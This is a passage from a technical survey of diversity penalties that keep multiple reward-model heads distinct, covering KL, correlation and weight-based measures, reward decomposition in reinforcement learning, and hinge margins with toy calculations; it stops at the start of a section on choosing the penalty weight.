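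$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j \neq i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\Vert\, P_j),$$

where $P_i$ contains head $i$'s probabilities for the two texts in a pair. The term comes from earlier work on recognising rare classes of images.

To test the term, they compared one head, three heads, and three heads with the diversity term. They ran this comparison twice: in a basic version, and in a full version that also ties the classifier's confidence to the preferences and selects informative training pairs. The figures are classification accuracies on a sentiment dataset and a dataset of offensive tweets, averaged over five runs:

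| Preference heads | Sentiment, basic | Offensive, basic | Sentiment, full | Offensive, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 75.9% | – | – |
| One | 71.8% | 75.9% | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| Three | 71.9% | 76.4% | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| Three, with diversity term | 72.1% | 76.7% | 73.1% | 77.8% |

The diversity term improved accuracy in all four comparisons, but the gains are tiny. In the full version, they are 0.3 and 0.6 points on test sets of 720 and 400 texts, or about two more correct answers in each. In the basic version, the gains are much smaller than the variation between runs. The table also reports the accuracy of the classifier, not the preference heads, so it cannot show whether the heads came to rank texts differently. In another experiment, choosing the training pairs on which the heads disagreed most, instead of choosing pairs at random, added less than 0.1 points, which suggests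 that the heads' disagreement carried little useful information.

The weight of the diversity term mattered more than its presence. At twice the standard weight, accuracy fell below that of three heads without the term, to 71.4% and 75.4%. At ten times the standard weight, it fell to 57.1% and 65.1%. The reason is in the formula. Suppose one head is confidently right about a pair and another becomes increasingly confident in the wrong answer. The second head's Bradley–Terry loss and the KL divergence between the two heads both grow roughly in proportion to the size of the second head's reward difference. If the weight is large enough, each further step towards confident error lowers the total loss. Capping the penalty would remove this incentive, but Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the weight at 1 or below.

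Their heads also form an ensemble, so a term that separates them on the training pairs works against accuracy. This conflict would produce modest gains at a small weight and large losses at a large one.

### Reward differences

A measure can also use the reward differences directly, without converting them into probabilities. The mean squared gap, $\mathbb{E}[(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)^2]$, ignores offsets but rises when a head's scores are scaled up. The correlation

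$$\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta_i)\,\operatorname{sd}(\Delta_j)}$$

ignores offsets too, and it also ignores scale because it divides by each head's standard deviation. The sparse mixture-of-experts model of Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, penalises the square of this correlation, averaged over all pairs of heads.

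The table compares three measures on the invented example, with its two responses in random order. For each pair of heads, it gives the share of response pairs on which the heads disagree and the value of each measure. A penalty on the squared gap or the KL divergence is meant to raise that value, while a penalty on the squared correlation is meant to lower it.

| Heads | Disagreement | Mean squared gap | Mean KL of predictions | Squared correlation |
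|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and $c + 10$ | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $c$ and $2c$ | 0% | 1 | 0.055 | 1 |
| $c$ and $l$ | 50% | 2 | 0.21 | 0 |
| $1.2c + 0.6l$ and $-0.2c + 0.4l$ | 50% | 2 | 0.17 | 0 |
| $c$ and $-c$ | 100% | 4 | 0.41 | 1 |
| $10c - 9l$ and $-9c + 10l$ | 97% | 722 | 10.6 | 0.99 |

The last pair of heads, which fits the labels as well as $c$ and $l$ do in a weighted sum, is a case of learner collusion. A penalty based on the squared gap or the KL divergence would strongly favour this pair, and larger coefficients would raise both measures further. Penalising the squared correlation instead moves training away from the pair, because the two heads are near-duplicates by that measure.

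Squared correlation gives the maximum penalty to the pair $c$ and $-c$, although they have opposite preferences. For example, if half of a population likes long answers and the other half likes short ones, a mixture with one correct head for each group would receive the maximum penalty. Leaving out the square would remove this problem, but training would then push pairs of heads towards opposite preferences even when the qualities they score are unrelated.

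Correlation also responds to some changes that leave rankings intact. Suppose one head scores correctness as $c$ and another as $c^3$. Cubing preserves order, so the heads agree on every pair. If the correctness values of the two responses are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the correlation of the reward differences is 0.77. Its square is 0.6, so the penalty is 40% lower than it would be for identical heads. Linear heads can lower the penalty this way only if the shared features already include a nonlinear function of correctness, but heads with hidden layers can compute one themselves.

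The order of subtraction matters too. A penalty usually subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's, so an accurate head has a positive mean difference. Correlation subtracts this mean, which removes the agreement that comes from both heads being right. Suppose two heads have independent reward differences with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Each head scores the annotator's choice higher in 98% of pairs, and the two agree on about 96%, but their correlation is zero. If the order is random, the same heads have a correlation of 0.8. The effect is smaller in the invented example, where putting the preferred response first changes the correlation between $\Delta c$ and $\Delta l$ from 0 to about −0.15. A designer can avoid the problem by randomising the order, or by dividing $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i\Delta_j]$ by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j^2]}$ without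 subtracting means, which gives the same value for either order.

A low correlation also doesn't show what each head measures, because it can't distinguish the mixed heads in the fourth row of the table from a pair in which one head measures only correctness and the other only length.

### Head weights

For linear heads on shared features, a penalty can compare the weight vectors without any data, for example through the cosine of the angle between them:

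$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{w_i^\top w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

Multiplying a head by a positive number does not change the cosine, and a constant offset is not part of the weight vector. However, two heads can have different weights and still rank responses identically. Suppose two features both record length, and one head puts all its weight on the first while another puts all its weight on the second. The heads' cosine is 0, but they give every response the same score.

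The link between weights and reward differences runs through the features. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences between the two responses, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j) = \frac{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i}\,\sqrt{w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j}}.$$

The correlation between two linear heads' score differences equals the cosine between their weight vectors for all heads only if every feature difference has the same variance and no two are correlated. Features from a language model are unlikely to meet that condition, so heads with weights at right angles can still produce very similar preferences. Comparing weights is even less informative for heads with hidden layers, because reordering the hidden units changes the weight matrices without changing any score.

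For ensembles, a weight penalty has the advantage that it can separate heads in directions the training pairs do not cover, where disagreement is useful. Measures of scores, probabilities or reward differences depend only on the responses in a batch. Nuclear-norm maximisation, which spreads an ensemble's weights over many directions, is one such weight-based method. However, a simple weight penalty also separates heads in the directions that the training pairs do cover.

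### The behaviour that each head would reward

Reward models shape behaviour, so a designer might compare what an agent would do if it pursued each head alone. Researchers in reinforcement learning tried this before anyone applied separation penalties to preference heads, but they divided up a reward supplied by the environment rather than one learned from human comparisons.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, split a reward $R(s)$ for reaching state $s$ into sub-rewards $R_1(s), \dots, R_n(s)$ that sum to it. They note that many such splits are valid but useless. Every sub-reward could be $R/n$, or one could equal $R$ while the rest are zero. They therefore want an agent to be able to collect each sub-reward without collecting the others. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the most of sub-reward $i$, and let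 $U_i^{\pi}$ be the expected amount of sub-reward $i$ that policy $\pi$ collects, with later rewards counting for less. Leaving aside weighting factors, the objective is to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i} - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j}\Big].$$

The first sum is large when each policy collects plenty of its own sub-reward. The second grows when a policy also collects sub-rewards meant for other policies. A neural network divides the original reward among the sub-rewards in positive shares that add up to one. Since the rewards in the games are never negative, no sub-reward can be negative and offset the growth of another, so the learner collusion of $10c - 9l$ and $-9c + 10l$ cannot occur.

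In a grid of 25 squares with a reward in each corner, the method assigned each corner to a different sub-reward when it had four sub-rewards, and divided the grid into halves when it had two. Training sometimes failed because a sub-reward shrank to zero before its policy had learned to collect anything. Grimm and Singh reduced this problem by giving the smallest sub-rewards more weight in the first sum, and they kept the best of four runs. On three Atari games, the method assigned nearly all of each reward to a single sub-reward. The least clear-cut case was *Seaquest* with five sub-rewards, where the largest share still averaged about 95%.

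Different behaviour alone is not enough, as a comparison with Independently Controllable Factors shows. That method is meant to find aspects of the environment that separate policies can control, and it does not use the reward. In the grid, its four policies each moved in one fixed direction, while Grimm and Singh's policies headed for the four corners.

Grimm and Singh also prove that a separated pair of sub-rewards leads to different behaviour. If policy $\pi_i$ collects at least $C$ more of sub-reward $i$ than $\pi_j$ does, the two policies must visit different states to some degree:

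$$\delta \geq \frac{(1-\gamma)\,C}{2R_{\max}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of states the two policies visit (0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap), $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The guarantee is weak at their settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, a difference of 10 in collected reward guarantees only that $\delta$ is at least 0.05.

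The practical obstacle is that computing $J$ requires running every policy from the same starting state, so the environment must allow resets to any chosen state. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement. Their agent predicts a probability distribution over its return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. The network divides the return into channels $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, predicts a distribution for each, and combines them into a distribution for the total. In state $x$, let $a_i$ be the action with the highest expected return in channel $i$, and let $F_{x,a}$ be the predicted distribution of the total return after action $a$. The separation term is

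$$J_{ij} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F_{x,a_i} \,\Vert\, F_{x,a_j}\big),$$

and training maximises it for every pair of channels, with a small weight of 0.0001. (In practice, Lin and colleagues use only the cross-entropy part of the KL divergence, which also rises when the agent is less certain about the return from $a_i$.)

Because this term compares distributions of total return, adding 1 to one channel and subtracting 1 from another leaves it unchanged. But it can also be zero when the channels are separate. Suppose a submarine can either rescue divers or shoot sharks, one channel tracks each source of reward, and both actions lead to the same distribution of total return. The KL divergence is then zero, even though the channels rank different actions highest. The term is largest when the channels' highest-ranked actions lead to very different total returns, so it can favour a channel whose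 highest-ranked action is bad overall.

Lin and colleagues tested versions with two and three channels on six Atari games, several of which have more than one source of reward. Averaged over three runs, these versions outperformed Rainbow, a leading game-playing algorithm at the time, on which they were built. Three channels did better than two on more complex games such as *Seaquest*, but the difference was small or reversed on simpler games such as *Gopher* and *Asterix*. Removing the KL term clearly affected performance. The channels had also been hard to separate while they all received the same features, and reward heads on shared features are hard to separate for the same reason. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the network an extra input that identifies the channel and modifies the features accordingly.

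In *Seaquest*, one channel came to track rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and the other tracked shooting sharks. The agent stayed near the surface when it followed only the first channel, and attacked sharks until it ran out of oxygen when it followed only the second. This is good evidence that the channels acquired different meanings, although the detailed analysis covers a single game with two easily separable sources of reward. Grimm and Singh had also used their learned policies to control an agent. In *Seaquest* and *Assault*, agents that could only choose among these policies improved faster at first than ordinary agents but ended with lower scores.

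A similar measure for reward heads could compare the responses that each head likes best. Let $y_k$ be the response with the highest score from head $k$ among several candidates. The counterpart of the Grimm and Singh objective for two heads is

$$J = r_1(y_1) + r_2(y_2) - r_1(y_2) - r_2(y_1).$$

This construction combines known parts and is not a published penalty. Its value depends heavily on the set of candidates. With a correctness head, a length head and two candidates, one with $c = 2, l = 0$ and the other with $c = 0, l = 2$, each head scores a different response highest and $J = 4$. Adding a candidate with $c = 3, l = 3$ reduces $J$ to zero because both heads now score it highest, although each head's ranking of the original two responses is unchanged. The measure is also vulnerable to learner collusion unless something limits the scores. With only the original two candidates, changing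 the heads to $10c - 9l$ and $-9c + 10l$ raises $J$ from 4 to 76.

Comparing probabilistic policies still depends on reward scale. RLHF usually penalises a language model, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from its starting behaviour $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal policy for head $k$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$ and there are only two candidate responses, equally likely at the start, this policy chooses each response with the head's Bradley–Terry probability. The KL divergence between two such policies equals the KL divergence between the heads' predicted preferences, so greater confidence raises it even when both heads favour the same response.

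### Contributions to the model's decision

Recent work on routed reward models returns to reward differences but weights them by their effect on the final decision. If the router gives head $k$ little weight on a prompt, its judgement there hardly matters. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues define the size of a head's contribution to a comparison as

$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\lvert \Delta_k \rvert,$$

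where $\pi_k(x)$ is the routing weight, and penalise the squared correlation between the contributions of different heads.

The router can lower this correlation without any change to the heads. If two identical heads have normally distributed reward differences, their contributions have a correlation of 1 under equal routing. If the router instead weights them 80:20 on half of the prompts and 20:80 on the other half, the correlation falls to almost zero, although the heads still agree on every pair.

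Wang and colleagues compared models that applied the same kinds of penalty to routing weights, to the size of reward differences, or to contributions. The penalties also encourage the model to rely on few heads for each pair and to make some use of every head, so the experiment does not isolate the diversity term. For each head, they selected the pairs from a dataset of Reddit posts where its contribution was largest. They then measured how often the head agreed with the full model, how often removing the head changed the model's choice, how accurate the head was, and how much more accurate it was than the average of the other heads.

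| Penalties applied to | Agreement with model | Choice changes on removal | Accuracy | Advantage over other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weights | 64.5% | 0.2% | 59.9% | 4.4 points |
| Reward differences | 61.7% | 0.1% | 58.2% | 4.8 points |
| Contributions | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% | 6.2 points |

The test selects pairs by contribution, which favours the model trained on contributions. When Wang and colleagues instead selected each model's pairs by the quantity it was trained on, the advantage over other heads was −0.4 points for the model trained on routing weights and 5.5 points for the one trained on reward differences. The contributions model therefore led the reward-differences model by less than a point on this measure, though its leads in agreement and accuracy remained large.

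The advantage over other heads is the most relevant measure of separation, because identical heads would have an advantage of zero however the router used them. Without any of the three penalties, the advantage was 0.1 points, and removing a head almost never changed a choice. With the other two penalties in place, raising the weight of the diversity term from 0 to 2 increased the advantage from 5.1 to 6.8 points. Removing a head then changed 10.0% of choices, up from 2.4%, while the full model's accuracy fell slightly, from 70.9% to 70.4%. The diversity term made individual heads matter more, but most of their advantage over one another was present without it.

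## How does a margin limit the separation, and how are its size and weight chosen?

A separation penalty with a diversity margin stops pushing two heads apart once they differ enough. Let $D_{ij}$ be the chosen measure of difference between heads $i$ and $j$, let $m$ be the margin, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the penalty. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; m - D_{ij}),$$

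where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss of the ensemble, weighted sum or mixture. Each term of the sum is a hinge. It falls in a straight line as $D_{ij}$ rises from 0 to $m$, and it is zero from there on. With a measure of similarity, such as the squared correlation $\rho_{ij}^2$, the hinge is reversed: $\max(0, \rho_{ij}^2 - s)$ penalises only similarity above a limit $s$.

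One training step looks like this:

```
draw a batch of preference pairs, with the two responses in random order
for each head k:
    delta[k] = score of first response - score of second response
loss = preference loss on the batch
for each pair of heads i < j:
    D = difference(delta[i], delta[j])      # averaged over the batch
    loss = loss + lambda * max(0, m - D)
take one gradient step on loss
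```

The penalty averages the difference between heads over the batch before applying the hinge. Applying the hinge to each comparison separately would push the heads to differ on every pair, even when one response is better in every respect. Small batches make this average noisy. If the true difference is exactly $m$, the estimate falls below the margin in about half of the batches, so the penalty keeps pushing the heads apart although they already meet the target. Larger batches reduce this effect.

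### Where the hinge comes from

A search of preprints found no hinge of this kind between reward heads or mixture components, so the penalty above is an untested combination of known parts. Those parts come from representation learning, in which networks turn images or other inputs into vectors.

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, trained a network to place images as points in a space with few dimensions. For two images at distance $d$ in that space, the loss is $\tfrac12 d^2$ if the images are similar and

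$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m - d)^2$$

if they are dissimilar. The first part alone would lead to collapse, since the network could make it zero by placing every image at the same point. The second part prevents this by acting like a spring that pushes two points apart when they are closer than $m$ and exerts no force beyond that. The limit matters because repelling pairs can be very numerous. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Hadsell and colleagues had 30,000 similar pairs and about 18 million dissimilar ones. In an ensemble of reward heads, the shared preference labels supply the attraction.

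Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, applied a hinge to spread instead of distance. Their network learns to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same image, which it could do trivially by producing one constant vector for all images. For each coordinate $z_j$ of the vectors, they therefore add the term

$$\max\!\big(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\,\big),$$

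where the variance is over a batch of images, the target $\gamma$ is 1, and $\epsilon = 0.0001$ prevents numerical problems. A coordinate that already varies enough adds nothing to the loss.

Several recent image models use hinges between vectors. *Hypersolid* (2026) penalises two vectors only when their cosine similarity exceeds a limit, and *Med-DisSeg* (2026), a method for outlining structures in medical images, offers a squared hinge on distance as one option for spreading vectors out. *ProLaViT* (2026) is the closest in purpose to keeping reward heads distinct, since it addresses a model that reasons about images in several steps and whose internal representations gradually became indistinguishable. Its penalty is the average of $\max(0, \cos(g_i, g_j) - \tau)$ over all pairs of steps, where $g_i$ is the mean vector of step $i$. It tolerates some similarity on the grounds that visual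 features naturally share common patterns. The same reasoning applies to reward heads that score correlated qualities.

*ProLaViT* also makes the limit $\tau$ learnable. Minimising the penalty alone would raise $\tau$ until the penalty vanished, so a learnable limit needs something to keep it low.

Mixture models have also used thresholds, but on component weights. *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference with Mixtures* (2020) adds a penalty when one component has more than 95% of the total probability, and another when any component has less than 1%. These thresholds guard against the counterpart of router collapse, but not against duplicate components, since two identical components with equal weights would incur no penalty.

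### A toy case with and without the margin

The following toy case is an illustration derived from the formula, not a published result. Each of two heads consists of a single number, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, and has the data loss $\tfrac12 H(\theta - \theta^*)^2$. Both heads have the same best value, $\theta^*$, and $H$ determines how steeply the loss rises away from it. The measure of difference is

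$$D = \frac{(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with means $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Moving both heads in the same direction changes the data loss but not $D$, so the best arrangement is symmetric around $\theta^*$. If the gap between the heads is $g$, each is $g/2$ from $\theta^*$. Until the gap reaches the margin, the total loss is

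$$\frac{Hg^2}{4} + \lambda\Big(m - \frac{g^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big) = \lambda m + g^2\Big(\frac{H}{4} - \frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The heads stay together if $\lambda$ is below $H\sigma^2/2$, because the last bracket is then positive. Above that threshold the bracket is negative, and the gap grows until $D = m$, where $g = \sigma\sqrt{2m}$ and the data loss has risen by $Hm\sigma^2/2$. With $H = \sigma = 1$ and $m = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5, the final gap is 1 and the data loss rises by 0.25.

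An unlimited penalty, $-\lambda D$, has the same threshold. It has no effect when $\lambda$ is below the threshold, but when $\lambda$ is above it, the gap grows and the total loss falls without limit. No value of $\lambda$ gives a moderate separation, whereas the hinge gives a gap of 1 for every value above 0.5. The table shows the gap that minimises the total loss for each penalty, including a squared hinge and a hinge on $\sqrt{D}$, with $H = \sigma = 1$ and $m = 0.5$.

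| Penalty | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.4$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\lambda D$ | 0 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| $\lambda\max(0, m-D)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lambda\max(0, m-D)^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| $\lambda\max(0, \sqrt m-\sqrt D)$ | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared hinge weakens as the gap between the heads approaches the target, so the gap always stays below the target. The hinge on $\sqrt D$ has no threshold, and small weights produce small gaps.

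Real preference losses are not quadratic, but unlimited penalties can overwhelm them too. Kim and colleagues' classifier, for example, lost accuracy at high penalty weights. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tests unlimited separation in language models. The experiment copies a partly trained model and rewards the copy for predicting differently from the original, which continues its ordinary training. When a geometric average combines the two models' predictions, the ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a measure of their spread. At a penalty weight of 1, the spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its usual value across model sizes, but the members' average loss also rose, cancelling 93% to 106% of the added spread. The cap in a hinge would limit such damage, but it would not make the extra spread more useful.

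The effect of separation on the data loss also depends on how a model combines its heads. The toy case describes an ensemble, in which each head has its own data loss. In a weighted sum with constant weights, the gap can change without affecting the data loss, so any positive $\lambda$ pushes the heads apart until they reach the margin, and a penalty without a margin leads to learner collusion. Weight decay brings back a threshold for $\lambda$, but a small one. In a mixture, a gap may itself lower the data loss.

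Some diversity measures have a built-in maximum. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trains several small sets of add-on weights for one language model and maximises the nuclear norm of their combined matrix, divided by the matrix's overall size. This ratio cannot exceed the square root of the matrix's rank, but the penalty keeps pushing the ratio towards this maximum whether or not the data support that much diversity.

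With a bounded measure, a margin allows legitimate similarity. For example, if correctness and length have a correlation of 0.8, two heads that predict them perfectly have a squared correlation of 0.64. A hinge with the limit $s = 0.64$ does not penalize these heads, whereas a plain penalty on squared correlation would make at least one of them less accurate.

### Heads that start out identical

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when two distributions coincide. Identical heads are therefore at the minimum of $D$, where its gradient is zero. The hinge gives such heads the largest possible penalty, $\lambda m$, and no push to separate them. For two heads that both give a response a probability of about $p$, the divergence between their predictions is

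$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)^2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are their reward differences. The gradient is proportional to the gap, so it fades as the heads approach each other. The mean squared gap has the same problem, and so do correlation and the cosine between weight vectors.

In the toy case, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes a gap below the margin to

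$$g\,\Big[1 + \eta\Big(\frac{2\lambda}{\sigma^2} - H\Big)\Big].$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the gap grows by 10% per step and takes 73 steps to go from 0.001 to 1. A gap of exactly zero stays at zero. With $\lambda = 0.55$, just above the threshold, going from 0.001 to 1 takes about 700 steps. A developer who stops early could mistake this slow start for a failure of the penalty.

Exact duplicates arise when a developer sets all heads to zero at the start or copies one trained head several times. The simplest remedy is to give each head different random weights. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) combines random final layers with random sampling of the data. It draws a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability for each model and training example, so each model trains on a different random subset containing, on average, half the data. Random initialisation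 is not always enough. The nuclear-norm work found that its randomly initialised ensembles still estimated uncertainty poorly, and attributed this to a lack of diversity.

Another remedy is to give each head a permanent source of difference. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) adds a different fixed random function to each ensemble member. Two members with identical trainable weights then still give different scores, so a separation penalty would have a direction to push them. The paper uses these functions instead of such a penalty because, in early experiments, the penalty often overpowered the training data and produced members that were diverse but inaccurate. *RewardUQ* ties each head to its own starting point for a similar reason. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data efficiently, also trains its reward heads with a term that discourages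 collapse.

A hinge on $\sqrt{D}$ keeps the gradient from fading when heads are close, because $\sqrt{D}$ changes at a constant rate as the gap grows. Bardes and colleagues put their hinge on the standard deviation instead of the variance for the same reason. They wrote that with the variance, the gradient would vanish as the vectors approached one another, and the vectors would collapse.

Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, tested this claim by training an image network with each hinge at many weights. Dizayee used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and did three runs at each setting. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier on the learned features, with dashes for settings Dizayee did not run.

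| Weight of hinge | Hinge on variance | Hinge on standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | – | collapsed |
| 0.01 | – | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | collapsed | 82.9% |
| 0.3 | collapsed | 88.2% |
| 0.4 | 84.8% | – |
| 0.5 | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| 100 | diverged | diverged |

Both hinges work at the default weight of 1, so the variance hinge does not always fail, contrary to what Bardes and colleagues suggested. However, the minimum weight it needs to prevent collapse is 35 to 130 times higher than the other hinge's. Runs with weights just above either minimum looked like collapsing runs for the first 35 to 50 epochs (passes through the data), similar to the slow start in the toy case.

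The standard-deviation hinge still has a threshold because of the constant $\epsilon$. Once the variance is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the square root hardly changes, and the hinge behaves like a variance hinge with a push $1/(2\sqrt\epsilon)$ times larger, which is 50 times for $\epsilon = 0.0001$. When Dizayee raised $\epsilon$ from 0.0001 to 0.01, with a single run per weight, the threshold rose about tenfold. The toy case shows the same pattern, since replacing $D$ with $\sqrt{D + \epsilon}$ lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 for the smaller $\epsilon$ and to 0.1 for the larger. At a gap of zero, the gradient of the square root is zero with $\epsilon$ and undefined without it, so identical heads need different starting points in either case.

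### How large can the margin be?

If the margin is larger than any difference the heads can reach, the hinge never reaches zero. The heads' accuracy is one limit on this difference. When two heads disagree about a pair, exactly one of them contradicts the label, so the share of pairs on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For two heads with accuracy $p$, that limit is $2(1-p)$, or 20% at an accuracy of 90% and 60% at 70%. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained an ensemble of twenty linear heads on a small Llama model, and their average accuracy on 485 held-out pairs was 58.6%. Two heads with that accuracy could disagree on up to 83% of pairs.

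Another limit comes from the measure itself. KL divergence has no upper bound, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative, does. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\Vert\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\big) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\Vert\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\big) \leq \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The bound holds because the average gives every outcome at least half the probability that $p$ or $q$ gives it, so neither logarithm can exceed $\ln 2$. *A non-asymptotic approach for model selection via penalization* (2021) states a general version for unequally weighted averages and notes that the bounded measure behaves like KL divergence when the distributions are close. The bounded measure's gradient therefore also vanishes when the heads are identical.

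Together, the two limits are stricter. On a pair where two heads choose the same response, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.216, which occurs when one head is certain and the other is at 50%. If the heads disagree on a share $d$ of pairs, the average divergence is at most

$$d \ln 2 + 0.216\,(1-d).$$

If two heads are each 90% accurate, $d$ is at most 0.2 and their average divergence is at most 0.31. They could not reach a margin of 0.5 without losing accuracy.

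A sensible margin is usually far below these limits, because only extremely confident heads can approach them. In the invented example, a head that scores only correctness and a head that scores only length have an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.05. With a margin of 0.3, the penalty would keep pushing these heads towards more extreme scores, even though they are already perfectly separated.

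*Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) deliberately uses an unreachable margin. Its hinge separates the representations of signals from different emitters with a margin of 1,024, although their distances typically lie between 0 and 2. The aim is to push the representations apart constantly, with no region of zero gradient. A further factor, $(1 - e^{-v})^2$, where $v$ is the shortfall from the margin, is meant to emphasise the closest pairs. But at these distances $v$ is always above 1,000, so the factor is effectively 1 for every pair and gives the closest ones no extra weight.

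It is safer to measure typical differences first. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, did so for a hinge that works in the opposite direction. Their method trains language models on mathematical problems and keeps each updated model $\pi_\theta$ close to its previous version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the penalty

$$\beta\max\!\big(0,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) - \delta\big)^2.$$

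Li and colleagues observed that the divergence was usually about 0.00002 and set the limit $\delta$ to five times that, 0.0001. They set $\beta$ to 1,000 to give the penalty an effective weight of around 0.1 when the divergence exceeded the limit by $\delta$. They prefer the hinge because an ordinary KL penalty also penalizes divergence within the limit. Their training runs were more stable than those of a competing method with an ordinary KL penalty, but the methods also differed in other ways.

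For reward heads, a developer could first train without the penalty and record $D$ between heads that differ only in their random starting points. The developer could then use attribute ratings, or measured disagreement among annotators, to estimate how far apart the heads should be. The margin belongs between these two values. But the margin can't make up for a poor choice of $D$. For example, heads that score $c$ and $2c$ have a mean KL divergence of 0.055, so they satisfy a margin of 0.05 even though they rank responses the same way.

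The margin can also grow during training. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026), a face recognition paper, uses a margin to push each face away from the centres of other people's faces. It sets this margin to 0.05 for the first ten epochs, 0.10 for the next eight and 0.15 for the last seven, so that stable clusters can form before the stronger separation begins. That margin shifts an angle inside a classification loss rather than acting as a hinge, but a developer could raise $m$ on a similar schedule.

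### More than two heads

With several heads, the penalty depends on whether the hinge comes before or after averaging. Suppose two of three heads are identical, with $D_{12} = 0$ and $D_{13} = D_{23} = 3$. The average difference is 2, so a hinge on the average with $m = 1$ gives no penalty despite the duplicate. Applying the hinge to each pair first, as in the formula at the start, gives a penalty of 1.

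Dividing the sum by the number of pairs keeps the size of the penalty comparable as heads are added, but it weakens the push on each pair. Ten heads form 45 pairs, so if only one pair in the toy case is too close, separating it requires a weight $\lambda$ above 0.5 with a sum and above 22.5 with an average. A developer who averages and adds heads without raising $\lambda$ may stop separating duplicates without noticing.

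Penalising only the closest pair, with $\max(0, m - \min_{i<j} D_{ij})$, avoids the dilution, but each step then separates just one pair, and the closest pair can change from batch to batch. *Maximal Matching Matters* (2025), which matches images with text, uses a smooth compromise. It represents each item by a set of $K$ vectors and averages $e^{a(s_{ij} - m)}$ over all pairs in the set, where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of two vectors and $a$ is a scale factor. The closest pairs dominate the average when $a$ is large, but the penalty never reaches zero, so it still slightly separates pairs that are already far apart.

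More heads also make a given margin harder to satisfy. If $a$ of $K$ heads choose the first response in a comparison, $a(K-a)$ pairs of heads disagree. With five heads, at most 6 of the 10 pairs can disagree, and with ten heads, at most 25 of the 45. The average rate of disagreement between heads therefore cannot exceed 60% for five heads or 56% for ten, and this limit approaches 50% as heads are added. Accuracy lowers the limit further. For heads with the average accuracy of 58.6% from the Llama experiment, it is about 51% with twenty heads, compared with 83% with two.

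How much the margin raises the data loss depends on how many directions the heads can spread in. In the toy case, a gap of 1 between two heads raises each head's loss by 0.125. With ten heads on the same line, each at least 1 from the next, the average increase is 4.1 per head, because the outermost heads must move far from the optimum. If the heads had nine or more dimensions with the same curvature, every pair could be exactly 1 apart with an average increase of only 0.225. Linear heads on a language model have thousands of dimensions, but the training pairs may vary strongly in only a few of them.

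### Choosing the weight

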